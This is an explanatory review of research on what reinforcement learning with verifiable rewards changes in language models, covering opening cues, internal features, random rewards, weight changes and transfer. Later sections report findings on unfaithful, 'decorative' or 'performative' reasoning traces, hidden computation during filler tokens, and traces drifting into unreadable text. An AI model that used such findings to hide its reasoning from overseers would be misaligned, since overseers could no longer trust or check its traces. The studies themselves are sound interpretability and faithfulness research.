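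The base model and the RL model ranked different tokens as most likely at about 4% of positions. Using the RL model's token at those positions raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from RL. The method also recovered at least 86% of the gain on MATH-500 for each of three pairs of models, including a pair based on Llama.

These responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the borrowed 4% amounted to roughly 250 tokens in a typical one. The responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's usual ones, although the base model had written 96% of the text. Each borrowed token becomes part of the base model's input for the tokens that follow, so it affects tokens that were not replaced.

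The first token borrowed from the RL model was always "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues supplied only that word and the base model wrote the rest, accuracy rose to 13.2%, which accounts for 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. To test whether these helped only because they stopped the base model from sampling at those positions, the researchers inserted the base model's own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed. Accuracy was then 14.7%, so most of the later benefit came from the RL model's particular choices.

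Many people associate reasoning models with words such as "Wait", which often come before a check. After RL, this model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3. In one successful response, the base model had just added 404 and 405 when a "Wait" borrowed from the RL model led it to check whether it had counted some cases twice. If RL had only taught the model to sound reflective, inserting these words by rule should help.

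Forcing the base model to write "Wait" greatly reduced its accuracy. Forcing it at section headings that followed a formula reduced accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Adding "Wait" whenever it was among the model's five most likely tokens reduced accuracy to 6.3%, and all 282 responses that received six or more insertions were wrong. Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening left accuracy at 0.26%. A milder rule that only made the start of words like "Recheck" more likely made no clear difference.

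In the successful responses to problems that the base model had failed, only about 2% of the replacements were opening or pause words, and about three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. The researchers didn't test these changes one by one, so many may have made no difference. The experiment shows that the useful changes are among the borrowed tokens and that their value depends on their position. It can't show how the RL model selects them, because that model had to process the whole response and was available at every step.

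Borrowing tokens also avoided some of the narrowing that often comes with RL. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined system solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be chance, but the lead over the RL model probably isn't. So the RL model's choices were useful on problems it rarely solved by itself.

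### Why do the studies disagree about openings?

The right opening recovered the whole RL gain in one study and about a third of it in the other. The results may differ mainly because the two teams started from different baselines, even with the same model. With Wang and colleagues' prompt, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 54.9% of MATH-500 problems without a cue, 71.5% with one and 75.4% after RL. With Zhang and colleagues' prompt, it solved 71.1% before anyone changed its opening, so that prompt had apparently already produced most of the improvement a cue could add.

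The choice of opening may matter too. Zhang and colleagues used "Alright" because their RL model did. Wang and colleagues searched for the best opening for this model and found "To determine", so Zhang and colleagues might have recovered more of the gain on AIME if they had also searched.

On harder problems, more of the gain from RL seems to come from word choices after the opening, although the evidence is mixed. On the 2024 AIME, Olmo-3-7B scored 12.0% without a cue, 23.3% with one and 35.2% after RL, so the opening recovered about half of the gain. But Qwen3-14B scored slightly higher with the cue (30.0%) than after RL (26.6%). That RL run was short, with 300 steps on the MATH training set, and an opening can match RL more easily when RL adds less.

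Finally, Wang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 31,744 tokens. Zhang and colleagues stopped them at 8,192, and their RL model already averaged about 6,500 tokens on AIME. An opening that starts the model on a long solution is less useful if the solution gets cut off.

### Are the base model's likeliest answers enough?

If RL only makes the model more confident in what it already prefers, one might get the same result by sampling differently, with no reward and no training. Power sampling does this by raising the base model's probability for each whole response to a power α and rescaling:

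new probability of y = (old probability of y)^α ÷ Z

With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. There are too many possible responses to list, so the software repeatedly rewrites parts of a response and tends to keep the versions that are more probable under the base model.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Karan and Du introduced power sampling in 2025 and reported results close to those of GRPO on MATH-500. It helped much less in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. Power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. On the 2024 AIME, the model scored 9.6% with power sampling and 10.0% with ordinary sampling. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 13.8% with power sampling and 9.6% with ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most likely next token worked about as well, at 13.3%.

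The 8,192-token limit may have handicapped power sampling, which nearly doubled both the share of AIME responses with no final answer (from 12.2% to 22.4%) and the share that ended in repetition. The results therefore apply to this configuration and don't settle how well the method could do.

Even a complete failure of power sampling wouldn't refute the sharpening claim. Power sampling favors responses that the base model finds likely, whether or not they are right. If the base model writes one particular wrong solution twice as often as a right one, power sampling produces the wrong one 16 times as often. RLVR favors whatever the check accepts, including correct solutions that the base model rarely writes. These results do count against the idea that the model's own probabilities are enough and the reward adds nothing.

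### Inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the change in a model's internal states. At each token, a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produces a list of 1,536 numbers. Individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers use a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to re-describe the list. This SAE had a dictionary of 12,288 directions, called features, and approximated each list as a sum of at most 32 of them. SAE features often respond to something recognizable, such as a minus sign or the end of a paragraph.

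Two SAEs trained separately number their features differently, which makes it hard to compare a model before and after training. Du and colleagues therefore trained one SAE on internal states from the starting model and all its RL checkpoints. Feature 4974 then meant the same thing throughout, and they could measure how strongly it responded at each stage.

During 600 steps of RL, only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the final layers. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Features for the objects in a problem and their units grew weaker. Most of the visible change was in how the model set out its work.

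The accuracy scores are consistent with this. The reward required a correct answer inside a tag or box. Strict accuracy counts only such answers, while lenient accuracy counts a correct answer in any format. On one problem, the starting model correctly reached 7 but left out the tag. After RL, it did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tag, so its strict score rose from 0 to 1 while its lenient score stayed at 1.

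The team then added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's internal states while it was writing. Researchers call this steering.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Before RL, with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering reproduced the whole rise in strict accuracy, and that rise came almost entirely from format. The paper's abstract reports a recovery of about 80%, which doesn't match these figures. The small differences in lenient accuracy are well within the margin of error. For this short run on a small model, the style claim is close to true.

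The view that RL mainly taught the model a format becomes less accurate with longer training. Du and colleagues traced an apparent plateau in the run to a schedule that kept shrinking the updates. When they continued for 2,000 steps with a constant step size, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, up from 0.300 before RL, and strict accuracy reached the same level, up from 0.050. Of the roughly 36-point rise in strict accuracy, about 25 points came from answers that had been right but in the wrong format, and 11 from answers that had been wrong. The 11 points are uncertain if the test was as small as the one used for steering. But it makes sense that format improved first, because a model can learn a tag within a few dozen steps, while learning to calculate more reliably takes longer.

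The team also found a set of features that mattered for arithmetic. Removing them from the RL model reduced its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Adding the arithmetic features to the starting model recovered only 6 of the 34 points that RL gained in that test. These features stayed active as the response went on in the RL model but faded in the starting model. Steering can't easily add a calculation that the model has to sustain over many steps, though it can add a habit such as writing a tag.

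### What if the rewards are random?

As Clay and colleagues recount, Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random and even incorrect rewards could substantially raise the mathematics scores of Qwen models, although a model should learn nothing from random rewards. Other model families didn't show the same gains. Some researchers began to suspect that many successes of RL had little to do with the reward.

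Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics problems raised its scores on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and AMC. Training it on 10,000 varied chat prompts left its MATH score nearly unchanged and lowered its AMC score.

After 400 training steps on 100 mathematics problems, the SFT version of Olmo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction following hardly changed. Training on a broad mix of prompts made its scores collapse in all three areas.

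Clay and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model already tends to do. A model's common responses receive more of the random rewards. On a narrow set of problems, this strengthens existing habits, which helps if the habits are good. The explanation seems incomplete, because common responses also receive more of the below-average rewards, so random rewards give the basic policy gradient no direction on average. Chance effects may add up over many updates, or GRPO's limits on each update may favor common tokens, but they didn't vary the algorithm to find out.

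The gain may also come from contamination, which the Olmo 3 team warned about. Anything that makes a model's output more consistent may bring out answers it remembers from training. Researchers suspect that Qwen's training data included problems like those in popular benchmarks, but its developers haven't published the data. Good habits and remembered answers could both contribute.

A higher score for a Qwen2.5 model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless the researchers also tried random rewards. This doubt doesn't extend to all RL. The same random rewards that helped Qwen severely hurt Olmo's performance, so correct rewards matter a great deal in at least one model family.

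In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used correct rewards with OLMo-2-1B, a small model from the same family. They first trained it with SFT on GSM8K solutions after inserting mistakes into them. When every solution was faulty, its pass@2 averaged 13.8%, compared with 43.6% after SFT on correct solutions. RL then raised both scores to about 60%.

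They also tried SFT on just eight three-line examples, all of them wrong, such as one that adds 655 and 115 to get 26. These could teach the model how to lay out an answer but no arithmetic. After RL, this model reached 69.3%, while RL without any SFT reached 35.0%. The layout evidently helped RL a lot, perhaps because it let the grader recognize more of the model's correct answers. But the model already had the layout before RL began, and its accuracy still rose. RL also added 17 points after SFT on good data, when the model already knew the format. This was one small model on one set of school problems, but it is hard to explain such gains by format alone.

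### How much of the network changes?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after RL. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more than 8,000 steps of RL, the figure was 86%.

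Rounding may explain part of this. Developers store these models in a 16-bit format in which neighboring values around 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so smaller changes can disappear. But the same rounding applies to SFT, so RL does seem to make smaller changes than SFT does.

The changed weights were spread over nearly every layer. If RL affected only wording, one might expect them to be confined to the end of the network. The changes to each weight matrix also had almost full rank, so they couldn't be summarized as adjustments along a few directions. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same model, with equal or slightly better test scores.

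They think the changes are small mainly because the model trains on text close to what it would generate anyway. SFT on the model's own accepted responses also changed few weights, so the difference between RL and ordinary SFT may depend more on where the training text comes from than on the use of a reward.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked how small a change would be enough. They froze the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies them. For a weight matrix W, the modified matrix is

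W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, which many weight matrices can share. Each number scales a fixed pattern of changes across the network.

Training an adapter of 13 parameters (26 bytes) with RL raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. SFT reached only 83% and 84% with adapters of the same sizes.

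Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the two methods supply different amounts of information. If a model succeeds with probability p, the reward for one response carries on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit of information when the probability p of a correct answer is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. The GSM8K run scored 90,000 responses, so its rewards carried at most about 11 kilobytes in total. A worked solution contains more information than a single mark, but much of it concerns wording that doesn't affect correctness. One hypothesis is that SFT trains a tiny adapter to reproduce all of this information, which the adapter lacks the capacity to store. The solutions in the SFT test also weren't the model's own, which may have put SFT at a further disadvantage.

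How much of full RL's gain a tiny adapter can recover depends strongly on the starting model. On six mathematics benchmarks, an adapter of 196 numbers recovered 87% of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 29% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which hadn't been tuned to follow instructions. Full RL raised the latter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 13% to 40%, while the adapter raised it to 20%. This comparison is rough because the test has only 30 problems. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed fewer numbers than Llama models, and they mention earlier exposure to similar problems as a possible reason.

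The two studies of weights are compatible, since RL may change more than it needs to. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in every direction when RL could change any weight, while Morris and colleagues found that changing only a handful of numbers was enough on easy problems.

### Small changes and superficial ones

A small change to a response can have a large effect because everything the model has written affects what it writes next. Starting the first or second paragraph of Olmo's response with "Okay" raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%. Starting any of the next four paragraphs with the same word lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. The amount of changed text was the same in each case, which supports the objection to Lin and colleagues' count of changed tokens.

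The number of trained parameters is an equally unreliable measure of how much training changed a model. A 13-parameter adapter takes few bytes to describe, but changing one parameter can alter weights throughout the network, and each layer passes the result on to the next.

The size of a change limits how much new information it can contain. A method for solving word problems can't fit in 26 bytes, so nearly everything Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed for GSM8K must already have been in its weights. This is good evidence that RL on such problems draws on existing abilities. The style claim also requires that the model get no more answers right once the format is the same. The lenient scores from Du and colleagues' short run come close to showing this. The experiments with opening cues don't, because a model that writes "Answer: 1002" differs in much more than format from one that works through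 the problem and reaches 1251.

The result also depends on which problems the researchers choose. Du and colleagues compared RL with putting a few worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the examples raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% it reached after RL. On the harder competition problems in MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. The examples therefore recovered almost all of RL's gain on GSM8K but only about a third on MATH-500, though better examples might have recovered more.

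## Do the written reasoning steps mean anything?

RLVR usually checks only the final answer. If one response to "What is 17 × 24?" works through 340 + 68 and another discusses the weather before giving 408, both earn a reward of 1. The steps don't have to be true or even relevant to the problem, as long as they make the right answer more likely. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts RL gives models any incentive to write steps that reflect how they reached the answer.

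If the written steps were meaningless, critics could fairly say that a reasoning model only superficially resembles a person thinking, but its gain in accuracy would still be real.

A trace is useful if the model answers correctly more often after writing it, and faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. A trace can be useful without being faithful. For example, a row of dots could improve accuracy without describing anything. Whether the computation counts as reasoning is a separate question, because "I remember that the answer is B" could be a faithful report of a process that involved no reasoning.

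Researchers disagree about why writing a trace helps a model, but few doubt that it does. For example, the opening words that raised Olmo's scores worked by getting the model to write out a solution.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Nobody can check a long trace in ordinary English with complete certainty. Kambhampati's group therefore chose a problem in which a program can check every step. For *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest value of

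f = g + h

where g is the distance from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. Each trace listed the cells that A* had added to the list or explored, in order. A program could replay a model's trace and flag any illegal operation.

Researchers trained some models on 500,000 mazes, each with its own trace and a correct path. They trained others on the same mazes and paths, but with each trace taken from a different maze. They then trained both kinds of model further with GRPO, which rewarded correct paths and ignored the traces.

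| Type of maze | Training traces | Correct paths before RL | Correct paths after RL | Valid traces among correct paths, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | From the same maze | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1%, 98.2% |
| Without loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
| With loops | From the same maze | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1%, 43.4% |
| With loops | From another maze | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

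A model that wrote no trace found only 10.0% of paths in the mazes without loops. Models that wrote a trace found far more, even when the trace had nothing to do with the maze.

RL did not reliably improve the traces either. In the third row, the share of mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%, so the entire gain came from correct paths that followed invalid traces. On the competition problems that Wen and colleagues studied, by contrast, RL made sound reasoning more common.

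The fall in validity may be less serious than it looks, because one illegal operation makes a whole trace invalid. A trace of 1,000 tokens contains about 200 operations. If errors are independent, raising the error rate per operation from about 0.1% to 0.4% lowers validity from 81% to 43%, so the model could still have been following A* fairly closely. This explanation doesn't apply to the models trained on other mazes' traces, which never wrote a valid trace and still did better.

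These models were trained on irrelevant traces from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that a model that normally relies on its steps would do just as well if someone replaced them. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and irrelevant traces in the training data, accuracy dipped, then recovered as the share of irrelevant traces approached 100%. One explanation is that a model can learn to use traces that are always right or ignore traces that are always wrong, but has trouble when the two are mixed and it can't distinguish them.

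The same group found something similar when they fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions that break down into checkable parts. Models trained on incorrect intermediate steps with correct final answers outperformed those trained on correct steps (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025, *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*).

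### Dots instead of steps

An irrelevant trace may help because each extra token gives the model more computation. A transformer runs each token through a fixed number of layers, and later tokens can use the internal states of earlier ones, even when the earlier tokens are meaningless.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a model with 34 million weights to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item was a short string of digits, and the three had to add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. With lists of 12 items, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered at once, which is close to guessing, and 100% of the time when it wrote a row of dots first.

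The model needed special training to use the dots. Half its training examples contained written sums of pairs, which it could compute independently. Without such examples, or with examples in which each step depended on the last, the dots generally didn't help. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better with them.

Dots let a transformer do more calculations in parallel, but only written steps let it feed a finished result back in as input. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, this means a transformer with a long enough written trace can solve some problems that one with dots can't. These problems require a long chain of dependent steps, such as tracing connections through a network of any size.

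Some newer models can use filler without special training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) put the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer for 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on multi-step arithmetic rose from 45.8% to 57.0%, but none of the seven open models gained more than 1.5 points on that task. The gains from filler were also small compared with those from written steps on the same problems.

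In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens inside a model during the filler. They gave two large open models short systems of equations. A typical problem might state that a = 51 and b = 2a − 21, then ask for 3b − 79. The model has to work out 102, 81 and 243 before it gets to 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Across four kinds of task, the researchers could recover 82% to 94% of the intermediate values from the internal states at the filler tokens, using a second language model to pick out the likely candidates.

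To test whether the model used these states, the researchers copied them from one problem into another. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th among the model's candidates for the second problem, though the model gave that answer only 6.4% of the time. The states therefore affected the result, even though the dots were meaningless to a reader.

When DeepSeek V3 wrote its steps in words, each intermediate value appeared in its internal states just before the model wrote it down. So the written steps matched the computation fairly well on these simple problems. The dots show that a trace can be useful without being faithful, but they don't show how often ordinary traces are unfaithful.

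### Which steps affect the answer?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested individual steps in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and measured how much the probability of its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score for a step is the average size of the two changes:

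score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 30% to 10% when they aren't. The step then scores 0.11, the average of the two drops. The researchers called a step "decorative" if it scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changed the probability by an average of half a percentage point or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 30% to 60% of steps were decorative, depending on the model. Large recent models had fewer decorative steps, but they still made up about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6.

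Even steps that look like checking can have no effect on the answer. When the researchers introduced errors into the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, the model sometimes did not use the check and gave the wrong answer. They recovered the right answer in up to about half of these cases by adjusting the model's internal states to make it use the check.

The percentages probably overstate how many steps are empty. A step can score low because the trace contains the same result elsewhere, which makes the step redundant but not false. An early step can also score near zero even if everything later depends on it, because a model forced to answer after the third step of a 40-step solution will often fail whether or not that step is correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some causal pathways, and they found that later steps scored higher on average.

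They also removed steps and asked the model to answer from what was left. Removing the lowest-scoring half hardly affected accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This is good evidence that some steps are necessary, but weaker evidence that the others were useless, because the remaining steps may already contain results that the model could reach only by writing the removed ones.

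Training a model to write shorter traces avoids that problem. After training on solutions with half the steps removed, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. At least a third of its usual text was therefore dispensable. (The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 66%, but these figures imply 33%.)

### Easy questions and hard ones

Whether a model needs its trace depends on the question it is answering. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a model's text with its internal states. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's eventual answer from those states. They also had a second language model check whether the trace so far had indicated an answer.

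On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer from the beginning. When R1 was asked what people meant by "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% probability to one option before R1 wrote anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

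On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved at about the same rate as the model reading the text. For R1, the average gap between the two rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227. Smaller versions of R1 also reached their answers later in the trace than the full model did, as one would expect if they had to work out what the larger model could recall.

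This helps with the argument over "aha" moments. DeepSeek's developers had presented R1's use of the word as a striking sign of reflection. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person says "aha" after a sudden change of mental state, whereas the model has no such state, and the computation of its next token differs only because "aha" is now in the text. But a model's internal states can change before it writes the word. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, the probe predicted with 90% confidence that R1 would give an answer that was right for an older version of Python. R1 then wrote that the question specified Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

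Such examples don't establish a general rule. Realisations, reconsiderations and reversals made up 4.5% of steps in R1's less confident responses to MMLU questions and 2.0% in the responses where it was confident throughout. The difference is clear but hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that these moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief. The shift tended to come before the words in some tests and after them in others, and some tests showed no pattern. An "aha" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain, but a poor guide to when it changed its answer.

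### Traces that people can't read

More RL sometimes makes a model's reasoning traces less readable, which is evidence against the view that RL only teaches models to sound like a person reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with RL without SFT first, mixed English and Chinese in its traces. Sullivan and Koller (2026) recount in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that a penalty for mixing languages made the traces easier to read but reduced performance.

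OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in one of its traces. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that this is an efficient private code, since it repeats a word for no apparent reason. The commenter thinks o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person.

Some of the evidence for unreadable traces has not held up. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models and reported that R1 and some others often wrote nonsense. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test using a different company's copy of the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, the share of traces scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero, and R1 got more answers right. The first company had apparently been running the model badly, and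 Jose accepted the criticism.

Sullivan and Koller offer a theory of when drift occurs. They define drift as the KL divergence between human text and the model's text, and prove that SFT on a fixed set of examples puts an upper limit on it, while RLVR puts none because the reward doesn't depend on the trace. They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, and suggest that keeping traces readable may therefore reduce performance.

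The second proof supports less than that. Sullivan and Koller measure drift in the trace and the answer together. If people sometimes answer a question wrongly, a model that almost never does has drifted far from human text by this measure, even if it explains itself in perfect English. They acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce the drift, but argue that on problems people can't solve, the meaning of the steps would have to change too.

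Their experiment is more informative. They took three small base models and trained one version of each on GSM8K with SFT and another with RLVR, repeating every run five times. Other models then read part of each trace, without the question, and tried to guess its final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the guessing models did better with the SFT traces, even when the SFT and RLVR versions were about equally accurate. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

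Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its gain came from learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma started with almost no correct answers. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes with learning something new and doesn't occur when RL only sharpens what a model can already do. Their results fit that conclusion, but they tested only three small models on one dataset. The SFT models had also imitated clear human solutions, which the RL models never saw.

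The drift of reasoning steps away from readable language counts against the claim that a model is only learning to imitate the style of human reasoning, because such a model would be expected to keep sounding human. The drift isn't evidence of better reasoning either, since text that isn't rewarded for being readable can become unreadable without becoming more useful.

### Retrieval or reasoning?

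Kambhampati thinks traces help through what he calls approximate retrieval. He told Quanta Magazine that this lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this account, a reasoning model writes text that makes it more likely to produce something close to the solutions in its training data. He compares this to people mumbling to jog their memory, when the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful.

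The position paper puts a related idea more formally. For a task T, some added text A may raise the probability that the model solves it:

P(model solves T, given T and A) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

RL can then teach the model to write a suitable A for each task. The formula doesn't require A to make sense to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues present this as a speculative research direction. They object to treating traces as explanations, but they don't deny that traces improve accuracy. In a study by the same group, people who saw a trace or a summary of one were more likely to trust the answer, whether or not it was right.

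Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI is dismissive of this research. He told Quanta Magazine that the puzzle failures Apple reported came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. His reply doesn't cover the experiments on traces. Zhao and colleagues found decorative steps in large models released in 2026, and the finding that dots can replace steps has become stronger in newer models.

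Bubeck also said that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would, and that anyone could read the chain of thought behind its proof of an open problem in mathematics. OpenAI had published only a summary, which two human experts rewrote with another model's help. Anyone who runs OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS can read its raw traces, but the company has withheld those of its commercial reasoning models since 2024. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold theirs. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the steps in the strongest models are faithful, and a tidy summary doesn't show that they are.

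Approximate retrieval explains why a trace can be loosely worded, or partly wrong, and still help. It is less convincing for Brauer and colleagues' equations, because a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer to a problem with arbitrary numbers, and DeepSeek V3 held the intermediate values in its internal states and used them. Kambhampati could answer that the model retrieved a familiar method and filled in new numbers. A schoolchild who solves such equations by a method learned in class does much the same, and most people would call that reasoning, though of a routine kind. The retrieval and reasoning accounts predict different results when no familiar method fits the problem.

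## Does the training carry over to unfamiliar problems?

If RL has only fitted a model to the surface details of its training problems, the model should fail when those details change, whereas a model that has learned a skill should still succeed. Suppose RL trains a model on a card game where the rule in the prompt always makes a king worth 10. The model could learn to follow the rule, or it could learn to count a king as 10 regardless of the rule. Both habits earn full reward during training, so telling them apart requires changing the rule, for example by making a king worth 13.

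### When the rules change

This card game comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The model gets four cards and must make 24 from their values, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model followed directions through city streets, using compass points in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT, then either RL or more SFT, with the same amount of compute for each.

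| Task under the new rule | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, as text (share of steps correct) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, with pictures (share of steps correct) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL improved the model on every changed task, while more SFT made it worse. Most of the gap between the RL and SFT models comes from the SFT model's decline. On the text version of the directions task, the two models ended up 90.5 points apart, and RL's gain accounts for only 11 of those points. In the card game, the RL model still failed about 85% of the time under the new rule.

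The gain in the card game also depended on feedback. Chu and colleagues let the model revise its answer after a checker commented on it. RL raised success under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round, so the model may have learned to use corrections more than to read rules. The amount of SFT before RL mattered too. Without any SFT, Llama's answers were too disorganised to score and every RL run failed. After too much SFT, RL could not stop the model from applying the old rule.

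Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced SFT's failure to training prompts that never varied. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Models trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" failed when the prompt renamed these 1 to 4. The researchers then built a version in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring program still required the old ones. Success on this version closely tracked success on the original task, so the models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the instruction to use the new names.

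When the training prompts gave the four moves random names, models trained with SFT handled names they had never seen well. For harder puzzles, such as larger grids or five cards, the training examples also had to include worked reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on these tasks. But this result depended partly on RL, because the worked reasoning came from a copy of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had first trained on the same tasks with RL. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on a skill, but it doesn't show that SFT would have produced the skill without RL.

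For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also tries to close the gap between SFT and RL by filtering the SFT data. A model seems much more likely to learn to read a rule if the rule varies in training. RL may generalize better partly because it changes the model less, so the model keeps more of its existing ability to follow instructions.

### From mathematics to other subjects

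Gains from RL can carry over even to a different subject. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one with RL and others with SFT on a larger model's solutions. RL raised the average mathematics score from 27.7% to 53.8% and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 29.7% to 40.6%. SFT on long reasoning lowered the LiveCodeBench score to 21.9%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the RL model stayed at about 70% and the SFT model fell to 42%. The paper also surveyed more than 20 published models and found that gains carried over better in those trained with RL.

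The largest gain, on a set of planning questions called ACPBench, needs more caution. The base model scored 10.7% and the RL model 65.4%. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on problems from the same collection and measured 54.3% before RL and 66.1% after. The two studies' scores differ by less than one point after RL but by about 44 points before it, so most of the apparent transfer in the earlier study probably came from how the team prompted or graded the base model.

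Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave the same training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already been through instruction tuning.

| Test | Qwen before and after RL | Gemma before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5%, 87.4% | 80.9%, 82.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4%, 35.3% | 30.5%, 30.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4%, 47.3% | 38.1%, 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3%, 66.1% | 69.3%, 65.0% |
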